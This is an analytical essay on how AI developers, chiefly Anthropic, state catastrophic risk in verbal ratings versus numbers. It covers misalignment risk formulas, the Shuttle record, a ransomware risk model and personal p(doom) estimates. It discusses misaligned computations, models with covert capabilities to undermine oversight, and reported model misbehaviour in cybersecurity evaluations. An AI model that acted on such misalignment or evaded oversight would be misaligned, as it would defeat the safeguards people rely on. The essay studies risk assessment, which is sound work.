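For the next three months, Anthropic mostly rated new models by comparing them with old ones. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company's statement that its assessment of that model was unchanged since Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a similar argument, that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying properties, and that Fable 5 had been rated "very low". This is a reasonable way to save work, but each new rating then depends on the older one, so if Anthropic was wrong about Fable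 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 as well.

Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its rating to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In its September system card, Anthropic more specifically attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It did not claim to have found a dangerous aim in any model.

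Mythos 5 provides the clearest comparison in the series because Anthropic rated its risk "very low" in June and included it under a "low" rating in August. The August assessment also covered Model 2, which Anthropic described as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so most of the change seems to come from what Anthropic learned over the summer rather than from new capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August assessment for METR in October and, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned its method but affirmed the rating.

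### A scale without definitions

Anthropic says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the overall ratings come without probabilities. Bowman and colleagues explained in the pilot that they chose the name "risk report" because they wanted to describe the existing level of risk, not argue that Anthropic had achieved a predetermined one. That is a sensible aim for a first attempt, but it left "very low" without a fixed meaning.

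By August 2026 Anthropic had carefully defined many of the terms surrounding these ratings, including "severe", "known" and "pervasive". It describes misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). It counts even if nobody can observe it. But thezvi, who went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think a strict definition separated "very low", "low" and "medium". He accepted many of the claims about current models but was inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

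Without definitions, "very low" and "low" are easy to mix up, and Anthropic has done so itself. The summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described alignment risk as "low", while the body described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the card on 25 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who had read only the summary before then saw the risk described as "low", the same word Anthropic used in August to announce that the risk had gone up.

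The pilot has a similar slip. Bowman and colleagues described several sabotage threats as having "similar but low levels of absolute risk", then rated the total risk "very low". On a fixed scale this is impossible, because a total cannot be smaller than its parts. They probably used "low" loosely the first time, but readers can't tell which uses are loose and which are official.

### What a change of word can show

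"Very low" and "low" rank levels of risk without showing how far apart they are, so when the rating went up in August, readers learned the direction of the change but not its size. If Anthropic had privately drawn the line between the two ratings at 1%, a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change the published word, but a ninetyfold rise from 0.01% to 0.9% would not.

Anthropic partly addressed this problem in April by adding "but higher than for previous models", which showed readers an increase that "very low" alone would have hidden. Readers who already expected the increase learned less from this. A reader who was 90% sure that a much more capable model would carry more risk gained only about 0.15 bits from reading that it did, but would have gained 3.3 bits from reading that the risk had decreased.

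Readers also need a fixed comparison group to interpret "higher than". In April, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with all its previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares it only with earlier Sonnet models, which are generally less capable than the Opus models. From that comparison alone, a reader cannot tell whether Sonnet 5 poses more or less risk than Opus 4.6. The comparison group is different again for Opus 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a rating "higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", which means Opus 5 poses more risk than Opus 4.6 but leaves open how its risk compares with that of Mythos Preview.

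Even the direction is reliable only if the scale and the scope stay the same. If Anthropic's staff gradually got used to more capable models, they might call a risk "very low" in July that they would have called "low" the previous October, and the published ratings would understate the increase. The opposite is also possible, since a company under public scrutiny after an accident might choose a more cautious word for the same estimate.

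The scope has shifted in some respects. The February report called the threat "sabotage", and the August report calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings", though the specific pathways it lists are familiar from earlier documents. The main model changed from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and then to Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic also used its models more heavily inside the company as they improved, and more use means more opportunities for harm even if each use is equally safe. Because all these changes point toward greater risk, a reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's models have become riskier, but the ratings don't show whether a typical conversation with Claude has.

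Anthropic can also revise an old rating, as it did in August when it changed February's "very low" for non-novel chemical and biological weapons to "low". A chart of the ratings as first published would show an increase between the two reports that disappears when the corrected rating is used.

### Did the rating for automated research change?

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, reports that the risk from automated research and development "stays at 'low'". This seems to conflict with the February table, which lists the risk as "very low".

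The simplest reading is that the rating rose from "very low" to "low" and that the blogger was wrong to write "stays". Anthropic may have quietly amended the February rating in the meantime, as METR expected the company to update the public version of the February report. However, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR revised to account for the expected changes, still describes the February argument as one for "very low".

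The evidence Anthropic reported also points to an increase. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI assistance had made the company's internal research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. Axios reported that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, that test can't measure how much the model has improved.

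The blogger's choice of verb is a small mistake, but an easy one to make, because "very low" and "low" differ by a single modifier and people drop modifiers when they summarise. A change from 0.1% to 1% would have been much harder to miss. The blog post also lists only two ratings as having risen, those for misalignment and non-novel weapons, and puts neither above "low". In February, the ratings showed that Anthropic considered novel weapons the most serious of its four main threats. If the rating for novel weapons stayed at "low", all four have been rated "low" since August, and the ratings no longer rank them.

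### How Anthropic builds up the August rating

In the August report, Anthropic gives more than a one-word rating. It defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, minus the harm its safeguards prevent. It focuses on misalignment that emerges naturally in training, and argues separately that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It also argues that its list of pathways covers the important cases.

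The remaining risk, which Anthropic calls covered risk, has three parts: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists, for instance because it has observed examples. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs and would normally show up in training or testing, while context-dependent misalignment occurs in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For the two unknown kinds, Anthropic considers only severe cases, which could contribute to one of its listed pathways. Thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and thinks it might even be worse.

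Each part is the product of three factors, so the covered risk R is

R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

where p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can estimate the factors.

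Anthropic gives most of its risk estimates in words. It has already observed some misalignment, so the probability of this known kind is high, but it rates the expected harm as low. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely", and does not separately rate the harm this would cause. For context-dependent misalignment, it gives a single rating of low expected harm, which combines how likely the misalignment is with how much harm it would cause. It thinks safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate it from the unknown, pervasive kind.

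The formula improves on an unexplained "low" by making the argument easier to criticise. Readers can see, for example, that the case against pervasive misalignment rests mainly on its being improbable, because Anthropic is much less confident that it could limit the damage. They can also see that several claims depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

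### Two readers who accept every word

To calculate a total from these judgements, a reader has to replace the words with numbers. The figures below are invented for illustration. Reader A takes "high" to mean 90%, "somewhat low" 10%, "low" 1% and "very low" 0.1%. Reader B takes the same words to mean 90%, 30%, 10% and 2%. Both measure harm as a fraction of a reference catastrophe. The harm from pervasive misalignment has no rating, so both set it to 1, assuming that it would cause the whole catastrophe unless safeguards prevented it. The table restates Anthropic's "very unlikely" as a "very low" probability. Where Anthropic calls harm "likely" to be mitigated, the table lists the share left unmitigated as "low", and where Anthropic says "somewhat likely", the table lists it as "somewhat low".

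| Kind of misalignment | Probability × harm | Unmitigated share | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High × low | Low | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low × 1 | Somewhat low | 0.010% | 0.6% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (rated together) | Low | 0.010% | 1.0% |
| Total | | | 0.029% | 2.5% |

If the reference catastrophe would kill a million people, Reader A expects 290 deaths and Reader B expects 25,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 86, although neither disputes any part of the argument. They would probably also agree with its conclusion. Thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding that the claims make the covered risk "very low", and each reader's total is close to or below what that reader means by "very low".

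Both readers may be overestimating the safeguards. In ordinary English, an outcome with a 70% chance is "likely". If "likely to be mitigated" means a third of the harm remains and "somewhat likely" means half remains, Reader A's total rises from 0.03% to about 0.7% with every other value unchanged.

The unrated factor also affects the totals. If pervasive misalignment would cause ten times the harm of the reference catastrophe, Reader A's original total rises to 0.12% and Reader B's to 7.9%. That ratio is plausible, since a catastrophe that killed a million people would be small compared with one that ended human control over civilisation.

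The formula leaves out deliberately engineered misalignment, a risk that Anthropic separately rates "low". If "low" means the same there, Reader A must add 1% and Reader B 10%, which brings their totals to about 1.03% and 12.5%. The three parts that Anthropic analyses in most detail would then make up only 3% of Reader A's total and 20% of Reader B's. Anthropic may well be using "low" for a smaller amount here, but then the word has two meanings in one argument. Thezvi points out that a "low" rating for this part alone rules out "very low" for the whole, so he was puzzled that Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

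### How uncertainty can raise a rating

Apart from that problem, someone can coherently stand by an argument for "very low" and still rate the risk "low". Suppose Reader A accepts the calculation of 0.029% but recognises that the argument might be unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%. With a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, the average risk is 0.99 × 0.029% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.08%. If the summer's incidents raise that chance to 10%, the average becomes about 0.53%, nearly seven times as high. On Reader A's scale, the risk has moved from close to "very low" to closer to "low".

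In this example, the average rises even though the main argument hasn't changed, because a risk already near zero can be much higher than expected but only slightly lower. This is probably the best defence of Anthropic's decision in August, and thezvi agreed that uncertainty about the model of risk was reason enough to choose "low".

But Anthropic also explained its choice of "low" as "an abundance of caution". A company might keep its estimate at 0.08% and choose the higher rating only to be safe. Readers who took "low" literally would then overestimate the risk that Anthropic perceives. Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity by giving two numbers, the risk if the argument is sound and the average risk after allowing for the chance that it isn't.

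### The April dispute over keeping risk "low"

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, put a number on one of Anthropic's words. The original update on Mythos Preview mentioned an "achievable path", which readers could take to mean that Anthropic knew how to keep risk low as its models improved. Greenblatt objected that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had such a path if AI advanced as fast as the company expected.

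He then defined an "achievable" path as one with more than a 10% chance of success, and keeping risk "low" as holding the total existential risk that Anthropic imposes below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would judge it in advance. He assumed that Anthropic would be a leading developer of powerful AI within the next five years. Despite his objection, he thought Anthropic would probably avoid an existential catastrophe.

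Greenblatt's version specifies an event, a responsible company, an approximate period and a limit. The period matters because risk accumulates across reports. Suppose a reader takes "low" to mean a 1% chance of catastrophe in each six-month reporting period. The total risk would be about 2%, Greenblatt's limit, after two reports and about 9.6% after ten reports, or five years. A developer could therefore publish an accurate "low" every six months and still exceed the limit several times over. At 0.1% per report, the five-year total would be about 1%.

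Anthropic replied that the sentence referred only to fixing the specific alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and that it had not meant to claim it could fix all future ones. Another participant in the discussion had read the sentence as a claim to have a reliable method of speeding up work on safeguards. In a correction dated 10 April, Anthropic rewrote the passage to say that there was an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the failures it had already identified.

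The correction, made within three days of publication, clarified what the promise covered but not what "low" means. Anthropic kept the word in the preceding sentence, which is about the need for faster progress on safeguards, and neither adopted Greenblatt's 2% nor gave its own figure.

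## What stands behind a numerical risk estimate

Greenblatt's 2% was a definition of "low", so it did not show how large the risk was. An assessor can estimate the risk itself by counting how often an event has happened, by breaking the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by asking people for their judgement. The same figure, such as "1%", justifies different conclusions depending on which method produced it.

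| Source of the number | What a reader may infer from "1%" |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | The event happened in about 1% of past cases, and will keep happening at that rate if conditions stay the same |
| Risk model | The risk is 1% if the model includes the right steps and its inputs are correct |
| Personal judgement | Someone believes the odds are about 1 in 100, which is worth as much as that person's knowledge and skill at estimating |

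Many estimates combine all three, so it helps to know where each part of the number came from.

### Counting past events

The Space Shuttle is a rare case where people put numbers on a catastrophic risk and later events showed who was closer. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

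NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because Feynman collected the estimates after an accident had happened. Counting only the 110 flights after Challenger avoids this problem. NASA lost one Shuttle in those flights, an outcome with a probability of 37% on the engineers' figure and 0.11% on the managers'. The engineers' figure still fits the record much better, even though NASA had made safety changes in the meantime.

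The managers' estimate was precise but probably too low by a factor of about a thousand. Because they had given a number, others could check it against the flight record. If they had only called the risk "very low", they could have argued afterwards that a risk of 1 in 68 was very low for an experimental spacecraft.

There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Four years of widespread chatbot use without one would rule out only very high risks, since even a 53% yearly risk would leave a 5% chance of no catastrophe in that time. Those years would also cover only weaker models than the ones people are worried about.

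### Multiplying steps: a model of ransomware

When the whole event is rare or new, an assessor may still have data on some of its parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both mapping the steps that lead from a source of danger to actual harm and estimating how likely and how harmful each path is. An AI model's score on a test of dangerous skills is one input to this calculation.

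SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study of company frameworks, has published one of the most detailed attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

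The example they explain most fully is a ransomware attack. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands money both to restore the systems and to keep the data private, a method called double extortion.

The calculation starts with a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by starting with affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else, and narrowing that group down.

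| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware suppliers | 700 |
| Ten-person gangs with enough skill | about 200 |
| Gangs that attack companies of this size (40%) | 80 |
| Gangs that use double extortion (40%) | 32 |
| Gangs that break in through a software flaw (29%) | about 10 |

Only some of these inputs are observed frequencies. The 29% comes from a survey of ransomware incidents, but the team assumed that about a third of affiliates were gangs of the right kind. They found the evidence on double extortion unclear and chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. They considered anywhere from 1 to 40 gangs plausible.

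To estimate the number of attempts, they worked out that an average attack takes one person about five days' work, so six active members could carry out six attacks a week. They thought this was too many for a small gang and halved it, to about 150 a year. Working backwards from records of successful attacks, they got an estimate of 350 a year. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would attack 2,000 times a year. Multiplying the two lowest values gives 75 attacks and the two highest 20,000, a 267-fold range. But both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they are independent and their uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent range for the product is about 60-fold. The full model has many more inputs, with less regular distributions, so the team calculated its range by simulation.

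Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving through a network. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds, so its overall probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of each tactic succeeding, given that the earlier ones did. Small improvements in each tactic can therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed. An attack that needs eight tactics, each with an 80% chance of success, works 17% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 90%, the attack would work 43% of the time.

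### Adding AI and simulating the result

Nobody has data on how much an AI model of a given ability helps a ransomware gang, so the team asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. Each of the nine estimated how each part of the attack would change if criminals had AI models that could solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill.

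The team used a version of the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as repeated rounds of estimates with anonymised feedback and controlled interaction between experts. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of answers from each expert. The experts then discussed their reasoning in a workshop led by superforecasters and gave a second round of estimates.

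The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each run selects one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals that would disappear if the simulation mixed everyone's answers. The results form a distribution of possible yearly losses.

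In the ransomware simulation, a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average loss above the range covering the middle half of the results. Readers who saw only that range would therefore underestimate the expected harm.

The human panel worked only on ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists. They tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario, where its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the inputs were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Both estimates used the same risk model structure, so the gap came entirely from who supplied the inputs.

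In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for espionage by states and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated specialists predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the apparent fall in risk is a side effect of the method.

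The model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve. If either assumption is wrong, it makes the estimates too high. The model also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and relies on experts to allow for rare, extreme losses when they estimate averages, which could make the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

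The exercise is still more useful than a verbal rating because it lets readers find the input they disagree with and work out how much the disagreement matters, which a rating of "low" does not. For example, someone who thinks 80% of the gangs use double extortion can double the number of gangs, which doubles the expected loss without AI.

### Two famous personal estimates

Most risk estimates that reach the public come from personal judgement. People in AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI leading to disaster. Two senior people at Anthropic have given widely quoted answers, which might seem to contradict the company's own ratings.

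| | Dario Amodei | Evan Hubinger | Anthropic's misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | September 2026 | August 2026 |
| Speaker | Chief executive, answering a question on stage | Head of alignment science, in a personal post on X | The company, in a formal report |
| Statement | 25% | More than 10% | Low |
| Event | Things go "really, really badly" | AI kills all humans | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models |
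| Period | None stated | The next decade | None stated |
| AI systems | AI in general | Future AI, especially superintelligence | Anthropic's models at the time |

It is hard to tell which event Amodei's 25% estimate refers to. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes the question as being about AI ending "in disaster" and takes his answer to include serious misuse and threats to society. Amodei said he hated the term p(doom). He also gave a 75% chance that things would go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome. That is hard to believe, so his answer is probably best read as a rough division between good and bad futures.

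Hubinger's estimate is much clearer. The post that CBS News quotes specifies "within the next decade" and makes clear that the estimate is his own. But "more than 10%" gives only a lower limit, so he could mean 11% or 40%.

He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to a Sky News report carried by the British radio station Gaydio. His main concern was superintelligence, AI more capable than the best human minds. He feared it could arise when AI systems start building smarter versions of themselves.

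Both of his statements can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone. Together, these give a 10% risk. If models like today's add 0.01 percentage points, the total is 10.01%. If today's models were a hundred times as dangerous, the total would still be only 11%. Hubinger's figure is therefore almost useless for judging the risk from current models, as is a rating of current models for judging the risk over the decade.

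The risks from current models and later systems are partly connected, though. Hubinger said that AI's use of its own abilities to build smarter AI "is happening faster than we thought", and current models are doing this work. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's August report on "early signs of potential acceleration". If a current model helps build a later system that kills everyone, it is unclear whether the current model's rating should include that harm. An assessor who thinks it should would find it harder to accept both "low" and "more than 10%". The answer would depend on how much sooner the dangerous system arrives because of current models, and whether that leaves less time to make it safe.

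Other prominent figures have given similar estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. These people read the same arguments and know one another's figures, so their estimates are far from independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

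Axios also notes that, inside AI companies, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who uses it this way might change their estimate to 3% or 30% after one good argument. A casino's estimate of the chance that a roulette wheel will land on a given number would hardly change, because it rests on the wheel's design and thousands of spins. A reader can infer from Hubinger's post that a well-informed insider takes extinction seriously, but not that 10% is more accurate than 5% or 20%.

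Hubinger gave reasons for his warning, including that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Other researchers can dispute those reasons even though nobody can check his percentage. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

### Asking many people conditional questions

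A survey of experts can reduce the effect of one person's mood or eccentric views. It can also include conditional questions, which separate how dangerous a technology would be from how soon it will arrive. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, published such a survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly probability at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept such models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and governments required suppliers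 of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

These answers are much more informative than a single p(doom). They define the event and the period, and they suggest that the median expert expected the AI capability to multiply the risk by five and the safeguards to remove most of the increase. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% increases expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the chosen test until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it already did. This does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate of the risk had now become 1.5%.

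Experts who learned that AI had passed the test would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5%. One who had thought the capability was years away might decide that the test was easier than it seemed, and that passing it had less to do with making a weapon. Another might decide that AI was progressing faster than expected and give an estimate above 1.5%. The survey asked the experts what the risk would be if AI passed the test, but didn't specify that this would happen so soon. A developer who uses a conditional forecast should ask the forecasters again once the condition has been met.

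### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

The risk that Reader A calculated from Anthropic's August report rose after allowing for the chance that the argument was unsound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave the general formula for this correction in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the example of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth:

total risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

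Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. A reader finds the argument convincing but thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% in that case. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer improved the calculation and now claimed one in a billion, the reader's total would barely change. Only more confidence in the argument, or a lower risk if it fails, would make a difference.

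By the same formula, if the risk was 1 in 100 when their reasoning was wrong, the Shuttle managers had to be far more than 99.9% sure of that reasoning to justify their estimate of 1 in 100,000. Even a 0.1% chance of error would have added 1 in 100,000 to the total, as much as their whole estimate.

That level of confidence is difficult to reach. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI model was not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. That part had only seven components, but an assessor would have to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in its conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 50 components at 99.3% each, overall confidence would drop to about 70%.

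This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Barrett and colleagues note that an argument with several separate lines of evidence might do better. But even at 95% confidence, if the risk were 1% in the remaining 5% of cases, those cases alone would contribute 1 in 2,000 to the total risk, however small a risk the developer claimed.

Someone still has to estimate what the risk would be if the argument failed, and it is easy to set that estimate too high, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. If a physicist makes an error in a proof that a new kettle cannot destroy the Earth, the kettle is still harmless. The estimate should be the risk the reader would have assigned without the argument, which is tiny for a kettle but could be considerable for an AI system whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

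### Should developers have to publish numbers?

The main argument for numerical estimates is that without them nobody can tell whether safeguards are good enough. Murray and colleagues argue that capability thresholds don't measure risk, so a developer that relies on them cannot show how much its safeguards have reduced the risk or whether the reduction is enough. They also argue that regulators and companies could agree more easily on limits for expected harm than on limits for capabilities.

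Touzet and colleagues describe how such a requirement could work. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit this modeling, and regulators would compare the results with a maximum risk set in advance. The researchers found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers cannot offer many firm guarantees, because they train their models on data instead of designing the internal logic by hand. This makes probabilities more important for AI than for aircraft, but also harder to estimate.

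In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that limits on risk were better in principle than limits on capabilities, but that estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable enough to base release decisions on. They recommended using risk limits to help choose capability limits, and then basing decisions mainly on the capability limits. A company that followed this advice would have to explain why a particular capability corresponded to an acceptable risk, but would not have to claim to know the risk of each new model.

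It would also need to know what level of risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed answer. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry and academia to lay the groundwork for standard risk tiers. They concluded that a complete standard would need further work.

Developers have said little in public about why they leave out probabilities. xAI gives one of the few explanations, and a reasonable one, when it says that the probabilities of loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict directly. Developers may also have commercial reasons. According to Axios, many people treated Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. A company that published even a 1% chance of catastrophe could expect the same reaction, although this would be a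 poor reason to withhold the figure.

Working out a numerical estimate has some benefit even when nobody trusts the result. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence in a safety argument, and doubted that assessors could reach the very high confidence levels needed for catastrophic harms. They still recommend trying, because assessors must then search systematically for doubts and decide which ones matter most. An assessor who has to give each of the seven components a probability will notice any component that nobody can defend at 99.3%.

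That benefit depends on starting early. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI developers' safety arguments with those in established industries. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its risks throughout the design process, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. If a company calculated a probability at that point, it could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made. The estimate would be more useful during development, when the company could still change how it trained the model.

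A sensible requirement would therefore depend on what a developer can know. For cyberattacks, and perhaps for biological weapons, a developer could publish a model like SaferAI's, with a range for each factor and the reasons for that range. For loss of control, where few data exist for any of the steps, it could publish the range of its assessors' personal estimates, clearly labelled as judgement, and the probability they give to their main argument being wrong.

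Developers could also make more modest claims. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a given amount is at most a given percentage. The second claim sounds less reassuring, but a developer could defend it with much more confidence.

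## How to check an estimate when the outcome cannot be observed

A developer can defend a modest claim about risk in advance and still turn out to be wrong. Election and weather forecasters learn how accurate they are by comparing many stated probabilities with what happened. Nobody can do that yet for AI catastrophes, so readers have to check estimates using indirect evidence.

### How forecasters keep score

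Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. One forecaster says "30%" every morning. Another says "80%" on a third of mornings and "5%" on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 5% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. The second also has a better Brier score, for which lower is better. The first averages 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 and the second 0.085.

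The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an incident has a 10% chance of happening. Stating 10% gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Stating 1% gives 0.098 and stating 20% gives 0.1, so both are worse. If the rule didn't square the gap between forecast and outcome, the honest 10% would have an expected score of 0.18 and a dishonest 0% would have 0.10, so a company that believed the risk was 10% would get its best expected score by reporting no risk.

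Neither calibration nor the Brier score can be calculated without outcomes.

### Rare, distant and final events

Outcomes may be missing because the event is rare. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the average wait for one is a thousand years. Airlines can measure rare events by pooling data from millions of flights. AI developers can pool test runs and conversations in the same way, but they cannot do this for a global catastrophe because there is only one world to observe.

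The event may also be far in the future. In their 2025 pilot report, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk that a model's actions would contribute to "later catastrophic outcomes". If a model had planted a flaw in some software that summer, the harm might have come years later, after Anthropic had replaced both the model and the rating. Waiting would eventually show whether the harm occurred, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

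Waiting for the outcome does not help check an estimate if the event would leave nobody to record it. Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction has not happened, so the lowest forecast always scores best. A forecaster who said 0% would beat one who said 10% even if the true risk had been 50%.

### How little a quiet year proves

Suppose a reader thinks the yearly risk of a catastrophe is either 10% or 0.1%, and considers the two equally likely. A year then passes without a catastrophe. The probability of this is 90% if the risk is 10% and 99.9% if it is 0.1%, so the evidence favours the lower risk by 0.999 / 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1. The reader's probability that the risk is 10% falls from 50% to about 47%.

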